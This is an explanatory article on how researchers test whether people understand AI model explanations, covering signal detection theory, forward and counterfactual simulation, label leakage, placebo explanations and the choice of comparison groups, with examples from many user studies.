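# Using signal detection theory to test whether people understand model explanations

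## What it means to test understanding of a model's explanation

An explanation of an AI model is anything that shows a person how the model reached an output or what one of its parts does, such as a heatmap, example images or written reasoning. Researchers in explainable AI produce explanations because a modern model is a very long list of numbers, and nobody can learn much by reading them. Testing understanding means checking whether a person who has seen an explanation can then do something that requires knowledge of the model, such as predicting its next output or noticing that its current one is wrong.

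Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those reported one, or 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because Suh and colleagues read only those 253 papers, and a paper can include a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had tested with users.

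### Three kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each piece of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The paper's method, LIME, marks "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. To get the scores, LIME makes many copies of the input with random pieces removed, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap.

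The scores should let a doctor decide whether to accept a particular prediction. They should also expose a model that gets right answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not been trained on. LIME showed that its predictions relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic.

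Other explanations describe a part of the model. An image-recognition network contains thousands of units that each produce a number for every image, and researchers can collect the photographs for which one unit's number is highest. They can also start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the resulting image produces an even higher number. If the collected pictures all show dogs' eyes, a viewer may conclude that the unit responds to eyes, but pictures of dogs' eyes usually include dogs' faces too, so photographs alone may not show which of the two matters.

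Images of this sort should let a person predict how the unit will respond to a new picture. Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people which of two new photographs would also activate the unit strongly. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a patch covered in a different place, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. People chose correctly 68% of the time with the artificial images beside them and 60% of the time with no example images, where guessing gives 50%. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) had people click where they expected the model to detect a feature in a new image, or describe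 the feature in their own words.

Many language models write reasoning text before they answer. It is appealing because anyone can read it, so a reader should be able to follow how the model got to its answer and see where it went wrong. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, give the example of a model working out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. At one point the model writes that each sprint is 60 metres. Levy and colleagues deleted the earlier sentences one at a time and had the model continue from what was left. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" made a real difference to that step, but deleting the sentence that restates the 60 metres did not.

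Eighty people answered 50 questions like this one, each time choosing from four sentences the one whose removal would change a later step. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test covers only the sentence that comes next, and a deletion that changes that sentence may well not change the final answer. So people might still follow the solution in outline, even though they could not reliably tell which sentences the model's next step depended on.

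*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explanation can fail in two ways. It may not match what drives the model, and people may not take from it what it contains. Researchers call the match with the model faithfulness, and they can often estimate it by computer, without human participants. Finding out what people take from an explanation requires testing people. The two also interact, because a person who fully understands an unfaithful heatmap has learned something false.

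### What researchers usually measure

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels. In application-grounded tests, specialists, such as doctors making diagnoses, use the explanation in their real work. In human-grounded tests, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally-grounded tests involve no people and compute a stand-in for quality, such as how few features the explanation uses. The tests become less realistic and less expensive from the first level to the last, and Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the results at each level to inform the others.

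Two of Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded tasks have become common. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output on an input before seeing that output. In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the model to give a different output chosen by the researcher. The term also covers the reverse task, in which the person predicts how the output changes when the input changes. All of these tasks have right answers, unlike the measures that much of the field has used.

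The most common measure of understanding is probably a satisfaction rating. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) quotes a review by Lopes and colleagues which found that a large portion of the literature evaluates explanations through questionnaires and interviews about user satisfaction. But a person can be satisfied with an explanation without having learned anything true about the model. Baer and colleagues found that ratings tracked people's ability to predict a simulated AI only when the explanations were fully correct, which users cannot check in practice.

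In preference studies, participants see two explanations side by side and choose the better one. Their choices don't show whether the preferred explanation is useful. Suh and colleagues found papers that compared a new method with a baseline containing grammatical errors or logical flaws, which almost any explanation would beat.

Researchers also measure how often people adopt the AI's advice, and they often interpret this agreement as trust or reliance. But agreement alone doesn't show whether the advice people adopted was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore separates mere reliance from appropriate reliance, in which a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. An older result shows why this distinction matters for explanations in particular. In the deception-detection task of *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions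 of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trusted the machine's predictions significantly more when the researchers highlighted words in the text at random. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so the extra trust cannot have come from understanding it.

To measure task accuracy, researchers ask people to predict the model's output, or to judge cases with the AI's help, and count the correct answers. This is an improvement, but the count doesn't show which mistakes people make. Someone who overlooks twenty bad outputs gets the same score as someone who raises twenty false alarms about good ones, though they need quite different help.

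### Signal detection theory

Radar operators faced this problem long before anyone tried to explain a neural network. An operator watching a noisy screen has to decide whether each blip is a plane or noise. If operators are scored only on how many planes they report, an operator can get the top score by reporting a plane at every blip.

Yost, Patterson and Feth, in *Acoustics Today* (2021), trace signal detection theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal signal detector there, and Spike Tanner applied it to human perception. David Green, then a graduate student, and John Swets, a new assistant professor, extended Tanner's ideas into a general theory of how people detect sounds and other stimuli. Their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the classic text.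 The Association for Psychological Science, in its profile *John Swets*, traces the theory back a little further, to radar experts in the Second World War, and credits Swets with applying it to the study of human decisions and later to medical diagnosis.

Signal detection theory starts with a yes-or-no judgment about whether a case contains a signal. When a person checks an AI's work, the natural choice of signal is a wrong output, and saying "yes" means flagging the output as wrong. There are four possible outcomes, because the output can be wrong or correct and the person can flag it or not.

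| | The reviewer flags the output | The reviewer lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The output is correct | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. Misses are the wrong outputs left unflagged, and correct rejections are the correct outputs left unflagged, so the first two rates determine the other two. A hit rate alone is weak evidence of understanding, because a reviewer who flags every output has a perfect hit rate.

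Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives an example that shows where the errors come from. A person looks down a street on a foggy night and wonders whether someone is coming. They hear something a bit like footsteps and perhaps see a faint outline. The theory assumes that the observer combines these cues into a single strength of evidence. This strength varies from night to night even when the facts are the same, because the fog and the observer's nervous system vary. Plotted over many nights, the strengths form two bell-shaped curves, one centered on weaker evidence for nights when the street was empty and one centered on stronger evidence for nights when someone was there. The curves overlap because an empty street sometimes produces stronger evidence than an occupied one, and nobody can avoid mistakes altogether in the region of overlap.

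Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, the usual measure of a curve's width. The farther apart the curves are, the less they overlap and the better the person can tell the two situations apart. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person needs before saying "yes". A criterion of zero lies midway between the curves, a positive one means the person is reluctant to say "yes", and a negative one means the person says it readily. Simple formulas estimate both sensitivity and criterion from a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

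Expectations and stakes move the criterion without making the signal any easier to detect. Someone waiting for a friend on the foggy street will take the slightest hint of footsteps as an arrival. An airport baggage screener has reason to search a suitcase on weak evidence, because a needless search takes only a few minutes, while missing a bomb could kill people.

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 outputs from a model, half of them wrong. Without explanations, the reviewer flags 50 of the 100 wrong outputs and 16 of the 100 correct ones. With explanations, the reviewer flags 84 of the wrong outputs, and anyone who counts only the errors caught will report a large benefit. But the reviewer also flags 50 of the correct outputs. In both cases, the reviewer judges 134 of the 200 outputs correctly, and the two evidence curves are about one standard deviation apart. The reviewer catches more errors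 only because they flag more outputs of both kinds. An explanation that doubled the reviewer's sensitivity could have let them catch the same 84 errors while still flagging just 16 correct outputs.

Accuracy held steady in this example only because half the outputs were wrong. If one output in ten is wrong and the reviewer flags at the same rates as before, accuracy falls from 81% without explanations to 53% with them, even though the reviewer can tell good outputs from bad as well as before. The same change in behaviour can look like a large gain, no change or a large loss, depending on what the researcher counts and how many of the outputs are wrong.

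Researchers have only recently begun to apply these ideas to explanations. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses hits and false alarms to assess the explanations that come with automated recommendations. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a result resembling the story of the reviewer. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, so the signal was the theme rather than an error by the AI. People who saw an AI's recommendation with an explanation needed less evidence to say the theme was there than people who worked alone, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. A recommendation without an explanation also lowered the criterion, by a smaller amount, so at least part of the shift probably came from the recommendation itself. The change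 in criterion is well supported, but each person judged only 20 sets of words, which makes individual sensitivity scores rough, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain in sensitivity.

A test of an explanation should show whether it changes what people can tell apart or only what they tend to answer. A change in what people tend to answer can still be useful. When missing an error would be very harmful, it is sensible for reviewers to flag on weaker evidence. But a supervisor can get that change by asking reviewers to flag more, without showing them any explanation.

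## Choosing a task with a known right answer

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so a researcher has to choose a task that stands in for it. Baer and colleagues treat success at such a task as evidence of understanding, but they accept that no single ability captures all of it.

Researchers score each response against a right answer, which is a fact about the model rather than the world. If a model labels a photograph of a husky "wolf", a person predicting the model's output should say "wolf". Researchers can usually get the right answers easily by running the model. The table compares five tasks that people could do.

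| Task | Where the right answer comes from | What a good score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | The model's output on a new input | Why the model gives that output |
| Counterfactual simulation | The model's output on a changed input | How the model treats inputs unlike the original |
| Predicting what activates a unit | The unit's measured activation for each picture | What the unit contributes to the model's output |
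| Identifying which reasoning step mattered | What the model writes after researchers delete the step | How the model would handle a different question |
| Stating the rule in words | The rule itself, if researchers built it in | Knowledge that people can use but can't put into words |

The last three tasks are harder to set up or narrower in what they test. Someone could predict a unit's activation perfectly without knowing whether the network will label the picture "dog". For reasoning steps, researchers must first decide whether a step has to matter to the next line or to the final answer. When people are asked to state the rule, their answers usually can't be marked because nobody knows the full rule that a large neural network follows, although this looks like the most direct test of understanding. Stating the rule can also give a different result from prediction, as some of Baer and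 colleagues' participants predicted a simulated AI accurately and then named the wrong rule.

Forward and counterfactual simulation require only a model that researchers can run, which is probably why they have become common.

### The two simulation tests

*ConSim* (2025) divides forward simulation into three phases. The person first reads a description of the task, perhaps with an explanation of the model as a whole. They then study some inputs and the model's outputs, with or without explanations of those outputs. Finally, they predict the model's outputs for new inputs, and their score is the share they get right.

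Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed showing people an explanation of the same output they were trying to predict. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that this often reveals the answer. For example, a LIME explanation can include the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore explained only the examples that people studied before making predictions.

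Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from a personal record whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds measured how much the explanations helped.

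In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, then predicted the model's output on the edited version. They did this once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original output. A program generated the edits, which made the test easier to run at scale than if people had written them.

One review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model called it positive. The program changed it to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and people predicted whether the model would call the new version positive. LIME had marked "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words, and both remained, which correctly suggested that the output would stay positive. Three of six answers were right before people saw explanations from LIME or one other method, and five of six were right afterwards.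 The question has a right answer because the model produces an output for the edited sentence, even though no real reviewer would write it.

Hase and Bansal also made sure the model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so that people could not succeed by giving the true label. Half the edits left the model's output unchanged, and participants had to answer every item.

Tests of five kinds of explanation produced only two statistically significant results. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (±9), from an average of 71%. Showing the most similar example the model had learned raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by about 10 points (±9), from an average of 63%. No method clearly helped on the film reviews.

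These results are weaker than they look. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one would pass the usual significance threshold by luck even if no explanation helped. Their combined explanation, which included LIME's, improved accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points. Either the extra material reduced the benefit of LIME's explanation or LIME's gain was partly luck. The failures are uncertain too, because margins of error of around 10 points could hide a useful benefit.

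### The same heatmap can help on one task and fail on another

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) objected that Hase and Bansal's participants always did the round without explanations before the round with them, so practice could have improved their performance. In Colin and Fel's own forward simulation experiments, each person saw only one kind of explanation or none. They collected data from 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 people for each of three sets of images.

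Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new images shown without explanations. They repeated this twice more with new images. Hase and Bansal's participants had complained that the examples were hard to remember, so Colin and colleagues let people look back at the examples during the test. One group saw heatmaps that marked the eye-catching parts of each image and were unrelated to the model. If seeing any heatmap made people concentrate harder, this group would improve too.

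The first model distinguished huskies from wolves mostly by the background, and it misclassified half of the images shown. People who had seen no heatmaps predicted its outputs correctly 62% of the time, averaged over the three tests. Accuracy was 82% with heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM and 59% with the uninformative heatmaps. A person who notices that the heatmap keeps highlighting the snow can work out the model's rule and apply it to a new photograph.

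The second model sorted leaves from two plant families that look alike to most people. Three methods reliably improved people's accuracy, from 75% to between 83% and 85%, but Grad-CAM was not one of them. The third model had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, and no heatmap helped. People were right 60% of the time both without heatmaps and with the best of the six methods.

Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the model uses, but not what it uses in that part. Knowing the location is enough when the answer depends on the background. But when both animals have ears in the same place, a bright patch over the ears doesn't show whether the model is responding to their shape, their width or something else. Consistent with this explanation, heatmaps helped less when the regions they highlighted looked similar across the two classes. The explanation fits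 the results well, but with only three pairs of classes, other differences between the image sets could account for them.

Standard automated measures of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help people. A method's success on one forward simulation test is therefore poor evidence that it will succeed on another, even when both tests use photographs and have two possible answers.

### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

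A heatmap only highlights parts of an input, but a language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested such explanations with counterfactual simulation. The participants were 28 student volunteers, and the model was GPT-4, from 2023.

The experiment used 50 yes-or-no questions, each with seven follow-up questions. In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, either reasoning it wrote before answering or a justification it wrote afterwards. Participants were instructed to predict GPT-4's answer even if they thought it was wrong, and they had to choose yes or no every time.

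Participants were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the gain in accuracy as measurable, but they report no significance test. They evaluated 100 questions for each of the seven types of follow-up, so if the predictions were independent, the standard error would be about 2.6 points, which is larger than the gain. The order was also fixed, so practice could have contributed, and the results are compatible with a small benefit from explanations or none.

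The type of follow-up affected accuracy much more than the explanation did. When the follow-up added background facts to the original question, the explanation raised accuracy from 76% to 82%. When the follow-up reversed an important condition, the explanation raised accuracy from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. One such pair starts with the question of whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answers no, explaining that Oscars have the wrong shape and are awards for acting. The follow-up is whether they could replace the pins if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. The explanation doesn't make clear which of the original reasons would still apply.

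Participants' notes also show explanations misleading them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded from it that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a plausible detail leading someone to a wrong prediction.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models acting as judges, which appeared to benefit far more. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, by about 30 points on average and that of the stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. But the judges could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth scored each refusal as wrong.

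In one typical condition, GPT-4.1 attempted 77% of the items without explanations and 92% with them. Its score over all items rose from 66% to 81%, but its accuracy on the items it attempted rose only from 86% to 88%. If each refusal were scored as a coin toss instead, the gain would shrink from 15 points to about 7. So a large part of the judges' improvement came from answering more often, which people could not do. The judges also agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

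Even a real improvement in prediction may reflect little knowledge of the particular model. In a second experiment, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used a model as the judge, with no human participants. The judge read one model's reasoning about a passage and predicted another model's answers about the same passage. A Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of that model by 24 points and predictions of two other models by 18 points on average. Most of the benefit probably came from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent model's answers. If people use reasoning text in the same way, they could score well on counterfactual simulation after learning mainly about the subject matter.

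### Reading an explanation or remembering it

Some forward simulation tests leave the explanation on screen while people predict the model's output, and others remove it. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) did both in *Rules or Weights?* and found that this choice can determine which explanation performs best.

They trained neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they are edible, using six attributes of each. They then approximated each network in two ways. The "weights" explanation gives every attribute a number, and the reader multiplies it by the attribute's value and adds up the results. The "rules" explanation is a decision tree, and the reader follows its branches by checking, for example, whether the alcohol content is above or below 11. Each of 340 online participants saw weights, rules or a mixture, and did 40 forward trials and 40 counterfactual ones.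 Participants could see the explanation on some trials and had to work from memory on others.

People who could see the rules correctly predicted the mushroom network's output 79% of the time, compared with 66% for people who could see the weights. Once they could no longer see the rules, the first group's accuracy fell to 64%. For the wine network, it fell from 75% to 64%. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them, and on the wine network they were more accurate from memory than the rules group, 72% to 64%.

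A test that keeps the explanation visible measures whether people can read it, which is appropriate if they will have it beside them at work. Removing the explanation tests whether they have learned something about the model that they can apply to new cases.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues' counterfactual task was closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original. Participants had to find the smallest change to one attribute that would switch the network's output. On the wines, they succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with rules. On the mushrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly. The chance of succeeding by guessing depends on how many of the possible edits would work, so these scores can't be judged against a 50% baseline.

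A person can understand an explanation and follow it exactly, but still make a failed edit and lose points because the explanation is slightly inaccurate. For example, if the decision tree puts the boundary at 11% alcohol, a careful reader may move a wine just past 11%, but the network's own boundary may lie further away. Larger edits succeeded more often for this reason in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' computer simulations of the participants.

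Every group in the experiment saw an explanation. The experiment compared rules with weights, and reading an explanation with remembering one, but it can't show how much either kind of explanation adds to watching the network's outputs, which participants also saw as feedback after each forward trial.

### Whether prediction carries over to real decisions

In all of these tests, the person's only task is to predict the model's output. A doctor or loan officer has a different task, and may glance at the explanation or ignore it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a prediction test is therefore a proxy for the real task, and that its results may not carry over.

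Two experiments used the same 24 pictures of food and a simulated AI that decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate. One kind of explanation showed four plates the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the second, 102 people made the decision themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation.

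People predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation, at 64%. When they made their own decisions, their overall accuracy was again similar with both kinds, but on the plates that the AI got wrong, people who saw example plates answered 63% correctly, compared with 48% for people who saw ingredient lists. The prediction test did not show this difference, even on the AI's errors. Preferences also reversed, with 62% preferring the AI with example plates in the first experiment and 63% preferring the one with ingredient lists in the second. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

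They think the cause is mental effort. Predicting the AI forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which made them engage with the explanations. Eight of them preferred the example plates, as most people had in the prediction experiment.

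However, the prediction test in this study was poor. Participants could see the true fat content of every plate, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored about 75%, well above the participants' average of 64%. Hase and Bansal's balancing would have removed that shortcut, and a balanced test might have shown a difference between the explanations. The study shows that one prediction test missed something important about one kind of decision, but it is weaker evidence against prediction tests in general. The point about effort would still apply to a well-designed test.

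Baer and colleagues accept that prediction may not carry over to decisions, but they call prediction a minimal requirement. If an explanation can't help people predict a model in a controlled setting, where they have no other knowledge to use, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. This is a sensible reason to run a prediction test first, since the test takes few resources and can screen out explanations that convey nothing. Passing the test shows only that people can use the explanation when they have to pay attention to it.

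The reply is less convincing for people whose job is to catch errors. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' examples, the AI mistakes churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The four "similar" plates make the mistake easy to see, and a person can use what they know about food to reject the recommendation without knowing what the AI would do with the next plate. Baer and colleagues' controlled setting removes that knowledge. An explanation could therefore fail a prediction test and still help people notice wrong outputs, so a researcher who cares about error detection should test it directly.

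## Ruling out right answers that come from elsewhere

A person can pass a test of understanding without learning anything from the explanation. They may know the subject well enough to guess what a competent model would say, or the explanation may state the output. Researchers can rule out most such cases by choosing test items carefully and adding comparison groups.

### Knowing the correct answer

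Suppose a model classifies 100 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and gets 80 right. Participants have to predict its outputs. A participant who ignores the explanations and gives the correct label for each review will score 80% without knowing anything about the model.

Only the 20 reviews that the model got wrong can distinguish someone who understands the model from someone who simply gives the correct label. A researcher can keep all 20 and add 20 of the other 80, ten positive and ten negative. Someone who always gives the correct label would then score 50%, the same as guessing.

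Another shortcut may remain. If 16 of the errors are negative reviews that the model labelled positive, the model predicts "positive" more often than "negative", so a participant who always answers "positive" will beat chance. Hase and Bansal removed this shortcut too by using equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, both among those the model got right and among those it got wrong.

| Strategy | All 100 reviews | 20 right and 20 wrong | Four of each combination |
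|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the correct label | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Always say "positive" | 62% | 65% | 50% |

The full balancing leaves 16 usable reviews out of 100, because the model made only four errors on positive reviews. A researcher studying an accurate model may need to run it on a large pool of inputs to find enough errors.

Items still need to be balanced when a study includes a group that sees no explanations. Suppose participants in that group predict the model's output by judging each review themselves, and they are right 70% of the time, whether or not the model is. They will match the model on 62% of the 100 reviews. If the other group's explanations highlight words that help them judge 90% of the reviews correctly, they will match the model on 74%. The second group scores higher only because it judges reviews better, but the difference could be mistaken for a better understanding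 of the model. On balanced items, both groups would score 50%.

Baer and colleagues suspect that this problem affected an earlier study of image classification, in which people often succeeded, probably just by recognising what was in the pictures, even though the heatmaps highlighted the wrong places. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by using artificial data that participants could know nothing about.

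When people judge cases with an AI's help, agreement with the AI doesn't show whether they would have given the same answer anyway. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore collected a person's own answer before showing the AI's. Asking for an answer first takes extra time and makes people think about each case more than they might at work.

Another option is to choose problems that participants can't solve. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation. But when they saw only the answers, their judgments of whether the answers were right were 53.8% accurate, little better than guessing.

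### Assuming that the model is right

A person can do well at judging whether a good model's outputs are correct simply by trusting the model. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, asked people whether a model would correctly answer questions about pictures. Always answering yes would have scored 58%, and people with no experience of the model scored only 63%.

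To measure this tendency, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 small studies in *HIVE* with 950 online participants, comparing four methods of explaining image classifiers. Some methods produced heatmaps, and others matched parts of a picture to examples from the model's training data. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The pictures showed birds whose species most people can't identify, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanations.

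People shown Grad-CAM heatmaps believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. At those rates, they would have judged 68% of the predictions correctly if nine in ten had been correct, but 53% if half had been.

In Kim and colleagues' main task, participants saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. A general willingness to believe the model didn't help them, because they could choose only one.

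Other researchers have since used the HIVE framework to test explanations based on examples and concepts. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE relies on finely graded ratings of vague qualities, which are unreliable, and that it hides the scores some part-prototype models use to weigh one matching part against another. The second objection doesn't apply to the Grad-CAM results, but it is serious for any test that simplifies explanations, because participants may fail for lack of something the researchers removed.

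### Reading the output off the explanation

Suppose a model labels an article "sport" and explains that it is a sports story because it mentions a goalkeeper. Anyone who reads the explanation can predict the label without looking at the article. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this label leakage. Hase and Bansal identified three earlier studies that risked leakage by asking people to predict outputs for the same items the explanations described. One was by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, although they had taken the precaution of leaving the answers off their chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers.

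Researchers can prevent leakage by explaining only the examples that people study beforehand, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test. If people need to see an explanation of the test item itself, researchers can measure the leakage instead. In Hase and colleagues' method, an observer predicts each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both together. An explanation leaks if the observer can predict the output correctly from it alone. The researchers then calculate how much adding the explanation to the input improves accuracy, separately for leaking and non-leaking items, and average the two results.

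Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. Those 80 raise accuracy from 60% to 95%, and the other 20 don't change it. The ordinary gain is 28 points, but the adjusted gain is 17.5 because it weights the two groups equally.

Hase and colleagues mostly used a language model as the observer. On a set of commonsense questions, one model's explanations let the observer predict 92% of that model's outputs, slightly more than the 90% for explanations written by people. But the adjusted gain was about −1 point for the model's explanations and 15 points for the human ones. Three of the researchers also acted as observers on 600 items. They agreed with the language model observer about leakage on 78% of the items, and when they disagreed, it was more often because the researchers had spotted a leak that the language model missed.

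Leakage doesn't make an explanation bad. By the language model's estimate, about 85% of the human explanations leaked on the commonsense questions and 97% on a second dataset. At 97%, however, the three items in every hundred that don't leak determine half the adjusted score, which makes the score very noisy. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) also warns that frequent leakage can make the adjustment ineffective.

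*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study that used prediction from the explanation alone to show that explanations were useful, rather than treating it as a warning sign. That may be reasonable when the explanation consists of words highlighted in the input, since the reader still has to work out what they imply, but it is much less reasonable for free text that can name the output.

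### Feedback and easy items

People can learn a lot about a model just by seeing its answers. In another of Chandrasekaran and colleagues' tests, each participant saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different pictures, and guessed the model's exact answer. Some participants saw the model's answer after each of their first 50 guesses. On the last 50, without feedback, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 21% for participants who never got feedback. Those who got feedback had noticed, for instance, that the model usually says it isn't raining, whatever the picture shows.

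Explanations made no significant difference, with or without feedback. If the researchers had compared people who got both with people who got neither, they could have attributed a gain of about 30 points to the explanations when it came from the feedback. To avoid this mistake, researchers should give every group the same feedback and stop it before the scored trials, as Baer and colleagues did after 20 practice trials.

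The choice of items can also make an explanation look better than it is. When Kim and colleagues' participants chose among four predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps, they were right 71% of the time on pictures the model had classified correctly, but 26% of the time on pictures it had misclassified, where guessing gives 25%. Testing only the first set would have suggested success, although the heatmaps were no help in the cases where people most needed it.

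Researchers can prevent this by drawing items at random from both the cases the model got right and the cases it got wrong. Palod and colleagues gave everyone the same four problems, which made the groups easy to compare, and drew four more at random for each person so that the results didn't depend on a few hand-picked problems. Items can still differ greatly in difficulty, so Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend in *Explainability in Focus* that researchers analyse them individually rather than add up the scores.

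### What to show the comparison group

A group with no explanations shows how well people do from everything else in the test. This group should see the same examples and outputs as the other participants, and any other information that the explanation repeats. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The text described how much each input had contributed to the forecast and how accurate the model usually was. Judges estimated the size of the forecast's error correctly 39% of the time with the text and the underlying figures, 42% with only the figures, and 36% with neither. The fair comparison is between the first two groups, because both had the figures. The differences were not statistically significant, and the judges were language models.

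Kim and colleagues did not test a group without explanations, because the species names were hidden and people in that group could only have guessed. They compared their results with chance instead.

Giving people a meaningless explanation, or placebo, tests whether the mere presence of an explanation changes their answers. Colin and colleagues used heatmaps of eye-catching regions as placebos, and these did not improve accuracy. Agreement is easier to influence. *Beyond Satisfaction* cites a study in which people were much more likely to agree with an AI when given a meaningless explanation than when given none.

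Placebos can also do harm. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations that matched the model poorly lowered people's trust in a moderately accurate system, while ones that matched it well caused no significant drop. A real explanation could therefore do better than a placebo just because the placebo lowered trust, so a study also needs a group that gets no explanation.

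A shuffled explanation is a real explanation of a different input, so it has the right length and style and is a more convincing placebo than random text. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, the judges were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the correct one and 45.8% with a shuffled one. Both kinds of explanation raised the judges' confidence. A shuffled explanation may still contain true information about the model in general, such as which inputs usually matter most, so comparing it with the correct one measures only what people learn about the particular case.

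Researchers can also use an explanation of the same input from another model, as Hong and Roth did in their second experiment. If that explanation helps people just as much, they have probably learned about the subject matter.

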